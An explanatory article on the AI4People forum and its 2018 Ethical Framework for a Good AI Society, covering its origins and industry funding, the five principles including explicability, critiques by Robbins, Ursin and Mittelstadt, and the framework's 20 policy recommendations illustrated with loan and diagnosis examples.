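# AI4People and its Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society

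## The forum and what its framework set out to do

AI4People is a European forum on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). Atomium – European Institute for Science, Media and Democracy, a Brussels non-profit, launched it at the European Parliament in February 2018. The forum owes its reputation to a single paper by its scientific committee, which the philosopher Luciano Floridi chaired. *AI4People—An Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) sets out five ethical principles for AI and 20 recommendations for Europe. On its home page, the forum, now called the AI4People Institute, reports about 2,500 citations of the paper by the publisher's count (956 in the Scopus database) and places its own work "at the origin of the regulatory process that led to the AI Act", the EU's binding law on AI. Anyone can check the citation counts, but the claim about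 the law is the institute's own and needs independent evidence.

### From a summit to a forum

Floridi tried in 2016 to interest the EU in the ethics of AI. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) reports that a remarkable number of people told him he was wasting their time. He got his chance a year later, when Atomium held a Next Generation Internet Summit at the European Parliament on 6 and 7 June (Next Generation Internet, *NGI Summit at Brussels*, 2017). There he met Michelangelo Baracchi Bonvicini, Atomium's president, and Atomium-EISMD traces AI4People to that meeting. Next Generation Internet lists as the summit's supporters the Commission and the Parliament, through an EU-funded project, and six companies, including Elsevier and Microsoft, which later backed AI4People too. Johnson's *Next generation internet summit* (2017) reports that Robert Madelin, a former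 head of the Commission's digital department (DG Connect), framed the summit's topic. Madelin later joined the scientific committee, and the institute now counts him as its third founder.

Accounts of the starting date differ. *Defining A New Ethics for the Digital Age*, a case study that the University of Oxford submitted to the UK's national assessment of research, describes the project as "established in June 2017". An early page from Atomium-EISMD and a notice from Floridi's Oxford college, *Exeter Fellow Professor Luciano Floridi appointed chair of the Scientific Committee*, both give November 2017. Atomium-EISMD's three-year roadmap resolves most of the discrepancy. It places the organisers' agreement on a working agenda in November 2017 and a public kick-off in Brussels on 20 February 2018. Oxford does not explain its date, but the summit took place in June 2017, so the case study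 most likely counts from the meeting between the two men.

More than 50 delegates from companies and civil society groups came to the launch, and Roberto Viola, the head of DG Connect, was among the speakers. Atomium-EISMD announced there that AI4People "does not aim to define new regulations for AI" but would draft ethical guidelines to help governments design policies for a "good AI society". Atomium also argued that principles with European roots that people elsewhere could interpret would be useful to industry, because a multinational company needs one policy across borders and the debate on AI ethics differed between Europe, China and the United States.

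The roadmap covered more than a paper. In the second year, the forum was to become a permanent committee of experts, civil society representatives and industry partners. A charter of ethical principles for technology companies was to follow in the third year, and then an "AI Kitemark", an EU-wide symbol for ethically sound uses of AI, which companies could earn by signing the charter. These measures were mostly voluntary, although the plan set aside February 2020 for work on how to adapt law and regulation. The organisation now takes credit for the origins of a regulation, although it began by saying it did not want to write one.

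### Who wrote the text and who paid

The scientific committee had 12 members, including Floridi. Josh Cowls, his colleague at the Oxford Internet Institute, served as rapporteur, recording and reporting the group's findings, bringing the number of authors to 13. Most of them worked at universities, in fields including robotics (Raja Chatila in Paris), law (Ugo Pagallo in Turin, Burkhard Schafer in Edinburgh, Peggy Valcke in Leuven) and bioethics (Effy Vayena in Zurich). At the launch Atomium had described the 12 as experts from academia and civil society, but by the time they published, some of them worked in industry. The white-paper edition of the text, AI4People (2019), lists Monica Beltrametti at the internet company Naver, Francesca Rossi at both IBM Research and the University of Padua, and Patrice Chazerand at DigitalEurope, the technology industry's trade body in Brussels.

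The wider forum around the committee consisted of companies, EU officials, civil society organisations and media. Atomium promised that the committee and forum would develop the text together in several rounds. The paper thanks the forum's members for their feedback but does not record what they asked for or what changed as a result.

The Oxford case study names Atomium as the funder. Atomium-EISMD lists Audi, Elsevier, Fujitsu, Google, Meta (then Facebook), Intesa Sanpaolo, Johnson & Johnson and Microsoft as the founding members who, with Atomium itself, "initially supported" the work, but gives no sums. Two of the eight companies announced their involvement at the time. Audi did so when AI4People presented the recommendations at the Parliament, and a May 2018 notice, Financial IT's *Fujitsu gets involved in Social and Ethical Impact of AI* (2018), names Fujitsu's European laboratory as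 a founding partner. In the paper's acknowledgements, Floridi and his co-authors thank Atomium for its "generous support" and mention a British research-council grant for Floridi's own work. They also thank the project's partners without naming them, so someone who read only the journal article would not learn that Google, Facebook and Microsoft were backing the project.

This raises a concern because companies that build and sell AI were helping to pay for the ethics by which others would judge them. Fujitsu's laboratory chief openly looked forward to "shaping future ethical recommendations and policy-making concerning AI". *How Big Tech funds the debate on AI ethics* (Williams, 2019) quotes the Harvard law professor Yochai Benkler, who objects more generally that a university gives up its central role when it takes a firm's money to study the moral and political implications of practices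 at the core of that firm's business. According to Times Higher Education, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger accused companies of "ethics washing", meaning that they cultivate ethical debate to delay or avoid regulation.

Such critics could point to Floridi's other work. Williams found through freedom-of-information requests that Oxford had received at least £17 million from Google over five years, most of it apparently for technical research but some for work on AI ethics at the Oxford Internet Institute. EUobserver reported that Google and Microsoft funded the Digital Ethics Lab, which Floridi directed, and that he had declared money from Google and Facebook for a paper on AI principles. Neither investigation mentions AI4People, which Floridi chaired, or describes how its committee drafted its text.

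The paper answers concerns about funders' influence in one sentence, which states that the authors are "the only persons responsible for its contents and any remaining mistakes". Floridi told EUobserver that he does all his research and advisory work with full academic freedom and without influence from funders, and Meta said that it does not tie its contributions to specific positions or research outcomes. No author gave an affiliation with any of the eight founding companies, which also counts in the committee's favour, although Chazerand's employer, DigitalEurope, represents Google, Facebook and Microsoft in Brussels.

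That is a fair answer to the charge that a sponsor dictated the text, for which there is no evidence. It does not address a point that Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Toronto made to EUobserver. Abdalla argued that industry money can have an influence without changing anyone's mind, because academics who already think well of the technology industry are more likely to apply for posts that it funds. Their view then carries more weight in universities and in policy than it otherwise would, even if every author is sincere and independent. The recommendations do not settle the matter either, since they include both a new EU oversight agency, which the sponsors had little reason to want, and self-regulatory codes of conduct, which would have suited them well.

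The forum's sponsors and authors later became less separate. AI4People Institute's *Committee on Media and Technology* lists employees of Facebook, Microsoft and Elsevier as members of a committee for one of the forum's later reports. In 2023 Atomium-EISMD described a working group on ethical impact assessment that included two people from Fujitsu and others from Deloitte and Airbus. The scientific committee was to review the group's drafts.

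### Four opportunities, each with a risk

The 2018 framework describes what AI might do for people before it sets out any principles. Floridi and colleagues name four opportunities because, they say, human dignity and flourishing depend on four things: who we can become, what we can do, what we can achieve, and how we interact with each other and the world. This division works as a way of sorting the material, but they do not argue for it, and a different account of flourishing would have sorted the material differently.

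Under the first heading, the opportunity is self-realisation, meaning people's ability to flourish according to their own interests, talents and plans. The washing machine freed people, especially women, from drudgery, and automating other dull tasks could free more time for culture, company and better work. The corresponding risk is that AI devalues human abilities. The paper's concern is the speed at which old skills die out and the uneven spread of the resulting harm, rather than the loss of those skills as such, because people draw identity and self-esteem from their jobs as well as income. It mentions a universal basic income as one of the radical ideas the transition may require.

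The framework's next topic is human agency. AI offers a supply of "smart agency", much as engines once offered power, and people who can draw on it will do more, and faster. But responsibility may disappear if people come to regard a system as a black box that no one can understand. They will then also regard it as beyond anyone's control, and no one will answer for a death caused by a self-driving car or for an automated refusal of parole or credit. Floridi and colleagues think that, with careful design, delegating to machines can enlarge what people are able to do. They deny that people must lose whatever agency machines gain.

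The third pair moves from individuals to society. AI could help to cure diseases, run transport better, distribute resources more fairly and support coordination on more ambitious goals. The danger is a loss of control, which the framework describes in stages. People first stop taking part in a decision, then stop monitoring the system that makes it. Eventually they may be unable to prevent or repair the harm, and as they hand over more functions, such harms can accumulate and become entrenched. Control is closely related to responsibility, but it concerns whether anyone can still change an outcome rather than who must answer for it.

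Social cohesion, the last opportunity, is the most speculative. Problems such as climate change need cooperation on a huge scale, and the paper suggests that an algorithmic system could help a society cut its emissions. It calls this "self-nudging" and compares it to setting an alarm clock, or to not buying chocolate after deciding to diet, because in each case people bind themselves in advance and so keep their autonomy. The corresponding risk is that AI erodes self-determination, as people adjust their behaviour to the routines that make automation run smoothly. The comparison with dieting is limited because a dieter binds only himself, whereas a system for a whole society also binds those who voted against it, and the paper does not explain in what sense they have nudged themselves.

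### Underuse, overuse and misuse

Across all four pairs, the Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society distinguishes three ways of going wrong. Underuse means forgoing the benefits of AI out of fear, ignorance or overreaction, as in a public backlash like the one against genetically modified crops. Overuse means relying on AI too much, without ill intent. For instance, pilots or doctors may lose skills because a system has taken over the task, and then be unable to step in when it fails or is attacked. Misuse is deliberate, as when criminals use AI to run email scams. Fear of overuse and misuse may also lead a society to underuse AI.

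The framework deliberately treats underuse as an ethical failing, which sets it apart from a plain list of dangers. A hospital that turns down a reliable diagnostic tool harms its patients, even if nobody sees the harm. But the definition simply assumes that "use" means good use, and that a society which holds back does so for "the wrong reasons", with no test for telling wrong reasons from right ones. A moratorium on face recognition could count as underuse or as prudence, depending on who is judging. Floridi and colleagues also list "heavy-handed or misconceived regulation" among the causes of underuse, and here the framework's vocabulary comes closest to the interests of the companies behind the forum. This overlap doesn't make the idea wrong, but it makes the lack of a test more important.

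### The dual advantage

The 2018 framework argues that organisations should go beyond what the law requires because doing so benefits them in two ways. It treats obeying the law as necessary but not enough, just as a player must follow the rules but also play well to win. First, an organisation that takes ethics seriously can find opportunities that others miss, by spotting uses of AI that society will accept or even prefer. Second, it can avoid costly mistakes, in particular projects that are legal but that the public will reject. An organisation that is confident of avoiding such mistakes will also pass up fewer good options for fear of them. The framework calls these benefits the "dual advantage" of ethics, and concludes that they "amply justif[y] the expense" of consulting the public, being open and allowing people to contest decisions.

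They say the advantage works only where there is public trust and clear responsibility. People must see the benefits as meaningful, and the risks as something they can prevent, insure against or seek redress for.

The paper offers little evidence for this argument. It gives no figures for cost or profit, does not compare companies, and cites no firm that gained from an ethical choice. It relies on the analogy with the game and on an earlier article by Floridi. Its closest example is the backlash against genetically modified crops, which it mentions elsewhere for another purpose. The argument is plausible for firms whose customers can see what they do and can switch to a competitor. It is much weaker for a credit-scoring company whose subjects never chose it, or for a system whose errors nobody notices, because the public may never reject them. And because the argument appeals to self-interest,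 it gives firms little reason to do the right thing when that only costs them money.

### The organisation today

The forum has become the AI4People Institute, a non-profit registered in Belgium. The institute's *Our People* lists Baracchi Bonvicini, the forum's president in 2018, as chief executive. Madelin chairs the advisory board. Floridi, who has since moved to Yale, is listed as "First Chairman" of the scientific committee, but no current chair is named. The list of academic experts begins with Schafer and includes Virginia Dignum, another author of the 2018 paper. The committee was still active in 2023 and 2024, as WU Vienna's *AI4People Institute* records Professor Spiekermann as a member from August 2023 to May 2024. The institute also offers organisations a service similar to consultancy, in which it selects a team of academics to suit their needs, supported by professional consultants.

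The AI4People Institute's home page shows no activity dated 2026. The most recent item is a "Playbook" for applying ethical requirements in proportion to the system, which the institute presented at a summit dated 2 December, without a year. To recommend the Playbook, the institute uses half of the framework's "dual advantage" argument, calling an ethical perspective "the most effective way to prevent costly mistakes".

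## The five principles and the case for a fifth

By 2018, organisations had published so many lists of ethical principles for AI that the number had become a problem. Floridi and Cowls (2019) wrote in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* that the volume "threatens to overwhelm and confuse". For the 2018 framework, Floridi and colleagues therefore combined six existing lists instead of writing another. They compared these lists with the four principles of medical ethics and concluded that those four, plus a new principle called explicability, capture the meaning of everything in the lists.

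### Six documents, 47 principles

The six documents are:

- the Asilomar AI Principles, which the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, developed with participants at a conference in January 2017;
- the Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI, which the University of Montreal announced after a forum in November 2017;
- the General Principles in the second version of *Ethically Aligned Design* (December 2017), from the engineers' association IEEE, with 250 contributors;
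- a statement of March 2018 by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission;
- five principles for an "AI code" that a committee of the UK House of Lords proposed in April 2018;
- the tenets of the Partnership on AI, whose members include technology companies, academics and civil society groups.

Floridi and colleagues counted 47 principles in these documents and sorted them under the four principles of principlism, the approach to medical ethics that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in 1979. Principlism judges cases by beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), respect for autonomy, and justice. People who disagree about moral theory can often agree on these four principles and use them to discuss a case. Floridi and colleagues chose medicine as their model because they think bioethics is the branch of applied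 ethics most like digital ethics. In their view, both deal with new kinds of agents, patients and environments. Their only support for this comparison is an earlier book by Floridi.

Readers cannot easily check how the principles were sorted. The paper gives no criteria for choosing the six documents beyond calling their sources "reputable" and "multi-stakeholder", refers to a forthcoming article for the method, and has no table assigning each of the 47 principles to a heading. Cowls and Floridi's June 2018 draft, *Prolegomena to a White Paper on an Ethical Framework*, gives some more detail. It counts 44 principles in five documents, without the Partnership on AI. It leaves out five of the 23 Asilomar principles, which concern the practicalities of research, so 18 of the 44 come from Asilomar. For Montreal, it uses a text that was then open for public comment. Adding the Partnership's principles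 raised the total to 47 and left the five principles unchanged. The scheme may be robust, or headings as broad as "do good" and "avoid harm" may cover almost any principle.

The paper places at least one phrase under two principles. It lists the Partnership's aim that AI should "benefit and empower as many people as possible" under beneficence and the same words from Asilomar under justice. Both choices are reasonable, but they show that the result depended on judgement as well as on the documents.

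### Four principles from medicine

In the framework, beneficence means promoting the well-being of people and the planet. The sources differ on whose well-being counts. IEEE mentions humans, the Montreal Declaration refers to "all sentient creatures", and the European Group adds future generations and the environment. Floridi and colleagues group all of these under beneficence without choosing between them.

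Non-maleficence means preventing harm. The most common concern is privacy, which appears in all six documents. Other concerns include an AI arms race and the need for caution about how capable AI may become. Floridi and colleagues acknowledge that "do only good" and "do no harm" seem logically equivalent but maintain that they are distinct principles. They don't explain the difference, but examples can show it. A translation app that nobody finds useful does neither good nor harm, while a hospital system that saves lives but leaks patients' records does both, and judging it only by the lives saved would miss the leak. Floridi and colleagues also ask whether the duty falls on AI's developers or on the technology itself, "Frankenstein or his monster". They answer that the point is to prevent harm from either, which leaves open who is to blame when harm occurs.

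Autonomy in medicine is a person's right to decide about their own treatment. Patients mostly lose it involuntarily, when they no longer have the mental capacity to decide, but people who use AI willingly give up some of their power to decide. The framework's principle is therefore to promote human autonomy and restrict the autonomy of machines (how much they do without a human decision) so that people can always take control back.

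Floridi and colleagues call this a "decide-to-delegate" model. People decide which decisions to make themselves and may hand over others if there is an overriding reason, such as the machine doing the job better. They must be able to reverse that choice. For example, a pilot can leave the flying to the autopilot, then switch it off and regain full control of the plane.

The pilot is an easy case because the same trained person delegates the task, watches the system and takes back control. When a bank uses software to assess loans, the bank delegates the decision and the applicant cannot switch the software off. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, note that the medical principle concerns personal autonomy and guards against paternalistic treatment, whereas AI ethics is concerned with human autonomy in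 the face of increasingly autonomous systems. These concerns differ, since the bank's staff could keep complete control over their software while the applicant has no say. Floridi and colleagues recognise that not everyone has the same power to delegate, and say that the principle of justice addresses the consequences.

They find three meanings of justice in the documents:

- using AI to correct past wrongs, such as unfair discrimination;
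- making sure that people share the benefits of AI, or at least can share them;
- preventing new harms, such as damage to existing social structures.

The second meaning is closest to the use of the term in medicine, where justice usually concerns who gets scarce treatment. The third draws on the European Group's defence of "solidarity", meaning systems of mutual help such as social insurance. For example, an insurer that could predict each customer's illnesses might stop spreading the cost between healthy and sick people. None of the three meanings covers who gets to delegate a decision, so none resolves the loan applicant's problem.

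### The argument for explicability

Explicability, the fifth principle, has two parts. Intelligibility answers the question "how does it work?", and accountability answers "who is responsible for the way it works?". Floridi and colleagues introduce it by asking whether humans are the doctor who prescribes AI or the patient who receives it. Their answer is that we could be either, but that the situation is unequal, because a small number of people design systems that change the lives of almost everyone else. Put as steps, their argument is:

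1. The four principles of medical ethics do not cover everything in the 47.
2. What they leave out is the need to understand AI and to hold someone to account for it, which all six documents express.
3. Nobody can apply the other four principles to AI without such understanding and accountability.
4. AI ethics therefore needs a fifth principle.

The paper does not fully support the claim about all six documents. It lists "transparency" for Asilomar, "accountability" for the European Group, both words for IEEE, "intelligibility" for the House of Lords, and "understandable and interpretable" for the Partnership. It gives no wording for Montreal, and neither does the June draft. The paper quotes Montreal elsewhere on developers' responsibility for the risks they create, but uses that quotation for non-maleficence. IEEE is the only one of the six with a listed term for each half of explicability.

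A larger survey provides better support for the content of the principle. In *Artificial Intelligence: The Global Landscape of Ethics Guidelines*, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) analysed 84 documents, including the 2018 framework. (Vayena also sat on AI4People's scientific committee.) They identified 11 values, none of which appears in every document. The table shows how many documents include each value and which heading it falls under in the framework.

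| Value | Documents (of 84) | Place in the 2018 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | Explicability (intelligibility) |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Justice |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | Non-maleficence |
| Responsibility | 60 | Explicability (accountability) |
| Privacy | 47 | Non-maleficence |
| Beneficence | 41 | Beneficence |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | Autonomy |
| Trust | 28 | No heading; explicability helps to build it |
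| Sustainability | 14 | Beneficence |
| Dignity | 13 | Beneficence |
| Solidarity | 6 | Justice |

Transparency appears in the most documents, so Floridi and colleagues were right that writers on AI ethics care about something missing from the standard list in medicine. But anyone who had started from these counts, without medicine in mind, would be unlikely to have arrived at the same five principles. Beneficence appears in fewer than half the documents and autonomy in about two fifths. Privacy and responsibility are both more common than either, but they are not separate principles in the framework. At least 13 documents mention transparency without responsibility, so the two halves of explicability can also occur separately.

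The claim that the four principles leave out explicability is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can apply them without it. If a hospital must understand its software to avoid harming patients, then its duty to understand the software follows from non-maleficence, and the four principles already include that duty.

It is also unclear how much understanding the other four principles require. Floridi and colleagues say that for AI to do good and avoid harm, people must understand the good or harm it is actually doing. But a clinical trial can show that a drug works before anyone knows how, and a trial of an AI system could do the same. Floridi and colleagues also say that people who delegate a decision must know how AI "would act instead of us", but people may be able to learn this from a good record of its past behaviour. Finally, they say that holding someone to account requires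 some understanding of why things went wrong, although a law can make a manufacturer pay for a defective product without a full explanation of the defect.

A good record can mislead, which is the best reason to want more evidence than the record alone. One much-discussed model for predicting deaths from pneumonia treated asthma as a sign of lower risk, because the patients with asthma in its data had received intensive care and died less often. Using the model to decide whom to send home would have endangered such patients. Someone who could see what the model had learned would notice the error, while a test on similar past data might well have confirmed it. So the premise holds for some uses of AI, but the framework states it for all of them.

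### Is it a principle at all?

The most direct challenge to adding explicability as a fifth principle comes from medicine. In *Explicability of Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, Ursin, Timmermann and Steger (2021) examined seven white papers and statements by professional associations in radiology, a specialty in which AI is especially advanced. They found that the four existing principles provided nearly all the associations' reasons for wanting AI to be explicable. Under non-maleficence, doctors need to understand a system to avoid harming patients. Under autonomy, patients need an explanation to give informed consent, and under justice, they can demand one if a decision denies them care. Ursin and colleagues conclude that a fifth principle would add little and that longer lists weaken each item on them. They concede that naming explicability reminds doctors that communicating takes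 more effort than disclosing information.

The 2018 framework is meant to apply to both radiology and credit scoring. Its case for a fifth principle, explicability, is convincing for radiology, where doctors already have a professional duty to explain themselves, but less convincing for credit-scoring companies, which have no such tradition.

A defender can also reply that something can be useful to other principles and still be a principle itself. On one reading of principlism, principles sit between moral theories and practical rules, and they qualify because people with different theories can accept them and use them in real cases. Explicability passes that test. Medical ethics has a parallel in the proposed principle of "mutuality", under which people would look for ways the basic values can strengthen each other. This example shows that a principle about other principles makes sense,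 but because mutuality is only a proposal, it does not show that medicine needed one.

Floridi's earlier work helps the critics. Jobin and colleagues mention the view that transparency is not an ethical principle in itself but a "proethical condition" that enables or impairs other principles. That phrase comes from an article by Floridi and Matteo Turilli. The 2018 paper gives explicability much the same role, describing it in a heading as "enabling the other principles", but still counts it as a principle.

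Whether explicability is a condition or a principle matters when achieving it means giving up something else. An opaque system that is safe, fair and under control can still be faulted for its opacity if explicability is a principle, but not if it is only a condition, because then people need only as much of it as the other principles require. Porter and colleagues take a middle position in their template for showing that an AI system is ethically acceptable, using "4+1" principles with transparency in a supporting role. This fits the argument of the 2018 framework better than treating all five principles as equals.

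It would also help to assess intelligibility and accountability separately, since a single score for explicability would not show which one was missing. A company can publish every rule in its scoring system and still refuse to answer for the results, for example, or a hospital can accept full responsibility for a system that nobody understands. Understanding a system often helps to establish who is to blame, which is one reason to want both.

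### Robbins's catch, and some recent replies

In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, the philosopher Scott Robbins (2019) objects to the content of the principle as well as its status. He argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. He asks his daughter why when she hits her brother, but does not mind if she starts dancing and cannot say why. Similarly, a refused loan needs an explanation but a move in the board game Go does not, so requiring all AI to be explicable would block harmless uses. His example is a system that analyses emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 73% for human operators, and was about 30 seconds faster.

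Floridi and colleagues could accept much of this, because their own recommendation on explicability covers only systems that make "socially significant decisions". Robbins answers that once such a limit is precise, it classifies decisions and is no longer specific to AI. The system in his emergency example could also do more harm than he suggests. He writes that it cannot cause harm, because when it misses a case, the operator is no worse off than before. But in a footnote he reports a colleague's worry that operators may come to trust the system when it raises no alert, and so miss cases they would once have caught. The 2018 framework calls this overuse.

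The "catch" in Robbins's title is his argument about high-risk decisions. He says an explanation is useful only if someone can tell whether its reasons are acceptable. But if people already know the acceptable reasons for granting a loan, they can write them into an ordinary program and do not need machine learning. Explicable AI would therefore be useless when people do not know the acceptable reasons and unnecessary when they do.

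This goes too far, because recognising a bad reason is easier than writing a complete set of good ones. A loan officer can see at once that a system is wrong to mark an applicant down for skin colour, but may be unable to say exactly how income, debt and savings should combine in every case. A machine can learn that from data. Robbins accepts that explanations can reveal useful factors that nobody had thought of, and suggests coding these into an ordinary program too, but the programmer would still need to know how much weight to give each factor.

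Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) continue the dispute in *Justifiability and AI*, proposing to ask for justification instead of explanation. They distinguish the reasons that moved someone to act (motivating reasons) from the reasons that count in favour of an action (normative reasons). An explanation needs motivating reasons, which they think current techniques for explaining AI after the fact cannot supply. A justification needs only normative reasons, so they conclude that people can trust a justifiable model even if nobody can explain it. The proposal is attractive where good evidence supports a system's results, but it gives less protection against a model like the one for pneumonia, whose results looked justified until someone saw the reason for them.

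*Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* defends explanation on its opponents' own terms, by looking at what decision-makers need. A system's accuracy does not determine the quality of the final decisions, because a doctor or official still has to judge when to follow it. Other papers simply use the fifth principle. A health-law article, *Ethical-legal implications of AI-powered healthcare in critical perspective*, adds it to the other four because it opens the "black box". Critics have not stopped the principle from spreading, but they have given good reasons to vary what it requires with the decision.

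### An accurate diagnosis that nobody can explain

Suppose a clinic can buy a program that detects cancer in photographs of moles more accurately than dermatologists, but nobody can explain how it classifies a particular mole. Robbins discusses such a system and notes that it performs poorly on dark skin.

Beneficence is a reason for the clinic to buy the program, since it would find more cancers. Non-maleficence is harder to apply. The program would make fewer mistakes overall than the doctors, so refusing to use it would leave patients with a higher error rate, but the clinic could not tell in advance which patients the program's mistakes were likely to harm.

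The framework's account of autonomy seems to allow the clinic to delegate, because efficacy is its reason for ceding a decision. The doctor can overrule the program, but it provides no reasons for her to examine and is right more often than she is, so she has little basis for deciding whether to do so. The patient, whose autonomy medical ethics was designed to protect, has to consent to a biopsy without learning what the program detected.

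Justice requires the clinic to look beyond average accuracy. If the program misses more cancers on dark skin than on light skin, some patients may be worse off than if a dermatologist had examined them. The clinic can discover this by comparing results between groups, without understanding how the program works. It could then limit the program to groups for which the program does better than a dermatologist, but patients with dark skin would not share the benefit.

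The program fails the intelligibility part of explicability, but it can meet the accountability part if the clinic and the manufacturer agree beforehand who is responsible for its mistakes.

Experts disagree about what to do in such cases. Ursin and colleagues report that a 2018 French radiology white paper forbids doctors to use an algorithm's result, even as a second opinion, if they cannot explain it to the patient. Robbins would allow the mole program, because a positive result leads only to a biopsy and dermatologists themselves struggle to describe what a malignant mole looks like. He does not discuss patients whose malignant moles the program misses.

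The 2018 framework can support either answer. Its warnings about underuse and its allowance for efficacy favour buying the program, but its requirement for a "factual, direct, and clear explanation" of significant decisions counts against it. Floridi and colleagues accept that AI involves trade-offs, but they do not rank the five principles or give a method for weighing them. Jobin and colleagues found the same gap in the guidelines they reviewed, as well as direct conflicts. For example, larger and more diverse datasets may reduce bias, but they are hard to reconcile with giving people more control over their data.

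Principlism has no fixed ranking either, but doctors can turn to professional codes, ethics committees and court rulings when its principles conflict. AI had few equivalents in 2018, so the framework depends heavily on the institutions its recommendations would create.

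## From principles to practice: the recommendations and later reports

Floridi and colleagues ended the 2018 framework with 20 recommendations, or action points, meant to move the debate from principles to policies and institutions. They sorted the points by the type of action policymakers should take.

| Kind | Points | What they ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Assess | 1–3 | Check whether courts can remedy harm from AI, which decisions people should never hand over to it, and whether existing law can keep up |
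| Develop | 4–11 | Create explanations, court procedures, audits, redress, trust metrics, an oversight agency, a European observatory, and legal tools and a fund for changes at work |
| Incentivise | 12–17 | Pay for socially and environmentally good AI, European research, cooperation between disciplines, ethics within research projects, test zones, and studies of public opinion |
| Support | 18–20 | Encourage professional codes of conduct, company boards that take responsibility for AI, and education |

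All six incentives are financial, but the framework gives no amounts. It also sets no deadlines and often does not specify who should act. Floridi and colleagues do not match the points to their five principles, although explicability clearly had the most influence. Points 4, 5 and 7 all depend on someone being able to find out how a system reached its decision.

### A refused loan

Points 4 to 7 cover what someone could do after a bank's automated system refuses them a loan.

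Point 4 would entitle her to an explanation that is factual, direct and clear. A bank could meet all three requirements by telling her "your credit score was too low", which she could neither check nor act on. A full list of the model's weights would give her more information but would not be clear. It might be most useful to tell her what would have changed the result, such as paying off a card debt first. Floridi and colleagues leave such choices to separate frameworks for each industry, which professional associations would help to write, so bankers could have a say in how much banks must explain.

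If she sued, point 5 would give the court ways to examine the decision, such as making the bank disclose commercially sensitive information. Where disclosure is too dangerous, the framework suggests zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. A bank might use one to prove that it had applied the same model to her as to everyone else, but that would not show that the model was fair. She would also need the money to sue and a legal claim, since a bank is usually free to turn down a borrower.

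A woman refused by a bank cannot tell from that one decision whether the bank treats women worse than men. Auditors could find out by comparing thousands of decisions, and point 6 of AI4People's framework recommends audits that look for unfair bias and other unwanted consequences. It also proposes a "solidarity mechanism", perhaps run with insurers, for severe risks in sectors that rely heavily on AI. It does not specify who would carry out or pay for the audits, or whether she would see the results.

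It also does not define unfairness. Suppose 60 of every 100 male applicants meet the bank's income threshold, but only 40 of every 100 female applicants do. A single threshold treats people with the same income alike, but it approves men at one and a half times the rate of women. Equal approval rates would require different thresholds for men and women. Auditors therefore have to choose a definition of fairness before they can report whether the bank meets it.

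Point 7 concerns redress. If the courts turn out to be inadequate, Floridi and colleagues suggest three additions:

- an AI ombudsperson, who would make sure that someone audits allegedly unfair uses of AI;
- a guided complaints process, similar to making a freedom-of-information request;
- compulsory liability insurance for certain classes of AI product, with premiums that make unreliable products more expensive.

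The ombudsperson would probably help her most, because she might not need a lawyer. But Floridi and colleagues do not say whether the ombudsperson could overturn the refusal, award compensation or only order an audit. The insurance proposal is mainly about robots and might not cover credit scoring. If it did, the bank or its software supplier would pay the premiums and could pass the cost on to borrowers. Floridi and colleagues also want a "clear and comprehensive allocation of accountability", but do not say how to divide it among the bank, the supplier and the credit bureau that provided her score.

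### An index, an agency and test zones

Other action points are meant to identify bad systems before they refuse anyone a loan. Point 8 proposes a "trust comparison index". An organisation would agree on measures of trustworthiness, users would help to benchmark every AI product on the market, and buyers would see a product's rating beside its price. The index could later lead to formal certification. It might help someone buying a voice assistant, but the loan applicant, who can choose a bank, does not choose the software it uses.

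Under Point 9, a more ambitious recommendation, a new EU agency would evaluate and supervise AI scientifically, much as the European Medicines Agency does for drugs. AI would also be monitored after release. Some organisations would have a duty to report problems, and other users would have an easy way to do so. Monitoring matters because a drug's rare side effects may appear only after many people have taken it, and a credit model can likewise fail when the economy changes. But a company may update its software every week, unlike an approved drug, whose formula stays the same. The framework does not specify whether an update would need a new evaluation, or even whether developers would need the agency's approval before they sell anything.

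Point 16 would relax rules instead of adding them. It calls for funding for "lawfully de-regulated special zones" where developers can test AI, like Japan's *Tokku* zones and Germany's test highways. AI4People's *On Good AI Governance* (2019) gives more examples, including Japanese zones for road traffic law in Fukuoka (2003) and data protection in Kyoto (2008), and a drone-testing zone in Antwerp's harbour (2019). Such zones can produce evidence about risk that a laboratory cannot, but they may also expose residents to risks that the law normally forbids. Floridi and colleagues say that "protection by design" is intrinsic to the idea, but they do not specify which rules a zone may suspend or whether residents must agree.

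### Mittelstadt's objection

*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), by Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at the Oxford Internet Institute, challenges the comparison with medicine that the 2018 framework relies on. Doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health and have a special duty to act in the patient's interest. They also have a long professional tradition and proven methods for turning principles into clinical decisions, and courts and licensing bodies can punish them. AI developers have much less of all this. Programmers don't need a licence, so they can't lose one for ignoring the principle of justice. Mittelstadt adds that agreement on broad principles can hide deep political and moral disagreement about what they mean.

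The action points partly answer Mittelstadt's objection. Point 18 recommends codes of conduct with specific duties, like those of doctors and lawyers, and point 19 recommends company ethics review boards, which might be mandatory. The courts, ombudsperson and agency would add external accountability. His objection is therefore much stronger against the five principles than against the whole framework, provided the recommendations are carried out. Each of AI4People's four later reports can be judged by how well it fills the gaps Mittelstadt identified.

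### 2019: who should make the rules

Ten people wrote the 2019 governance report, led by the Turin law professor Ugo Pagallo, and eight of them had also worked on the 2018 framework. They chose 14 "priority actions" that they thought governments and companies could start immediately:

- five "no-regrets" actions from the top down, such as national AI strategies, education and support for company boards;
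- four "forms of engagement" from the bottom up, such as public participation and test zones;
- five "coordination mechanisms" in between, such as letting users benchmark AI products.

Three of the 14 actions (public participation, cooperation between disciplines and a European observatory) appear in two groups, so there are only 11 different ones. Because they were chosen for being easy to start, they leave out the ombudsperson, compulsory insurance and a system of audits. They include explanations only as an addition to test zones, so the refused applicant gains little from them.

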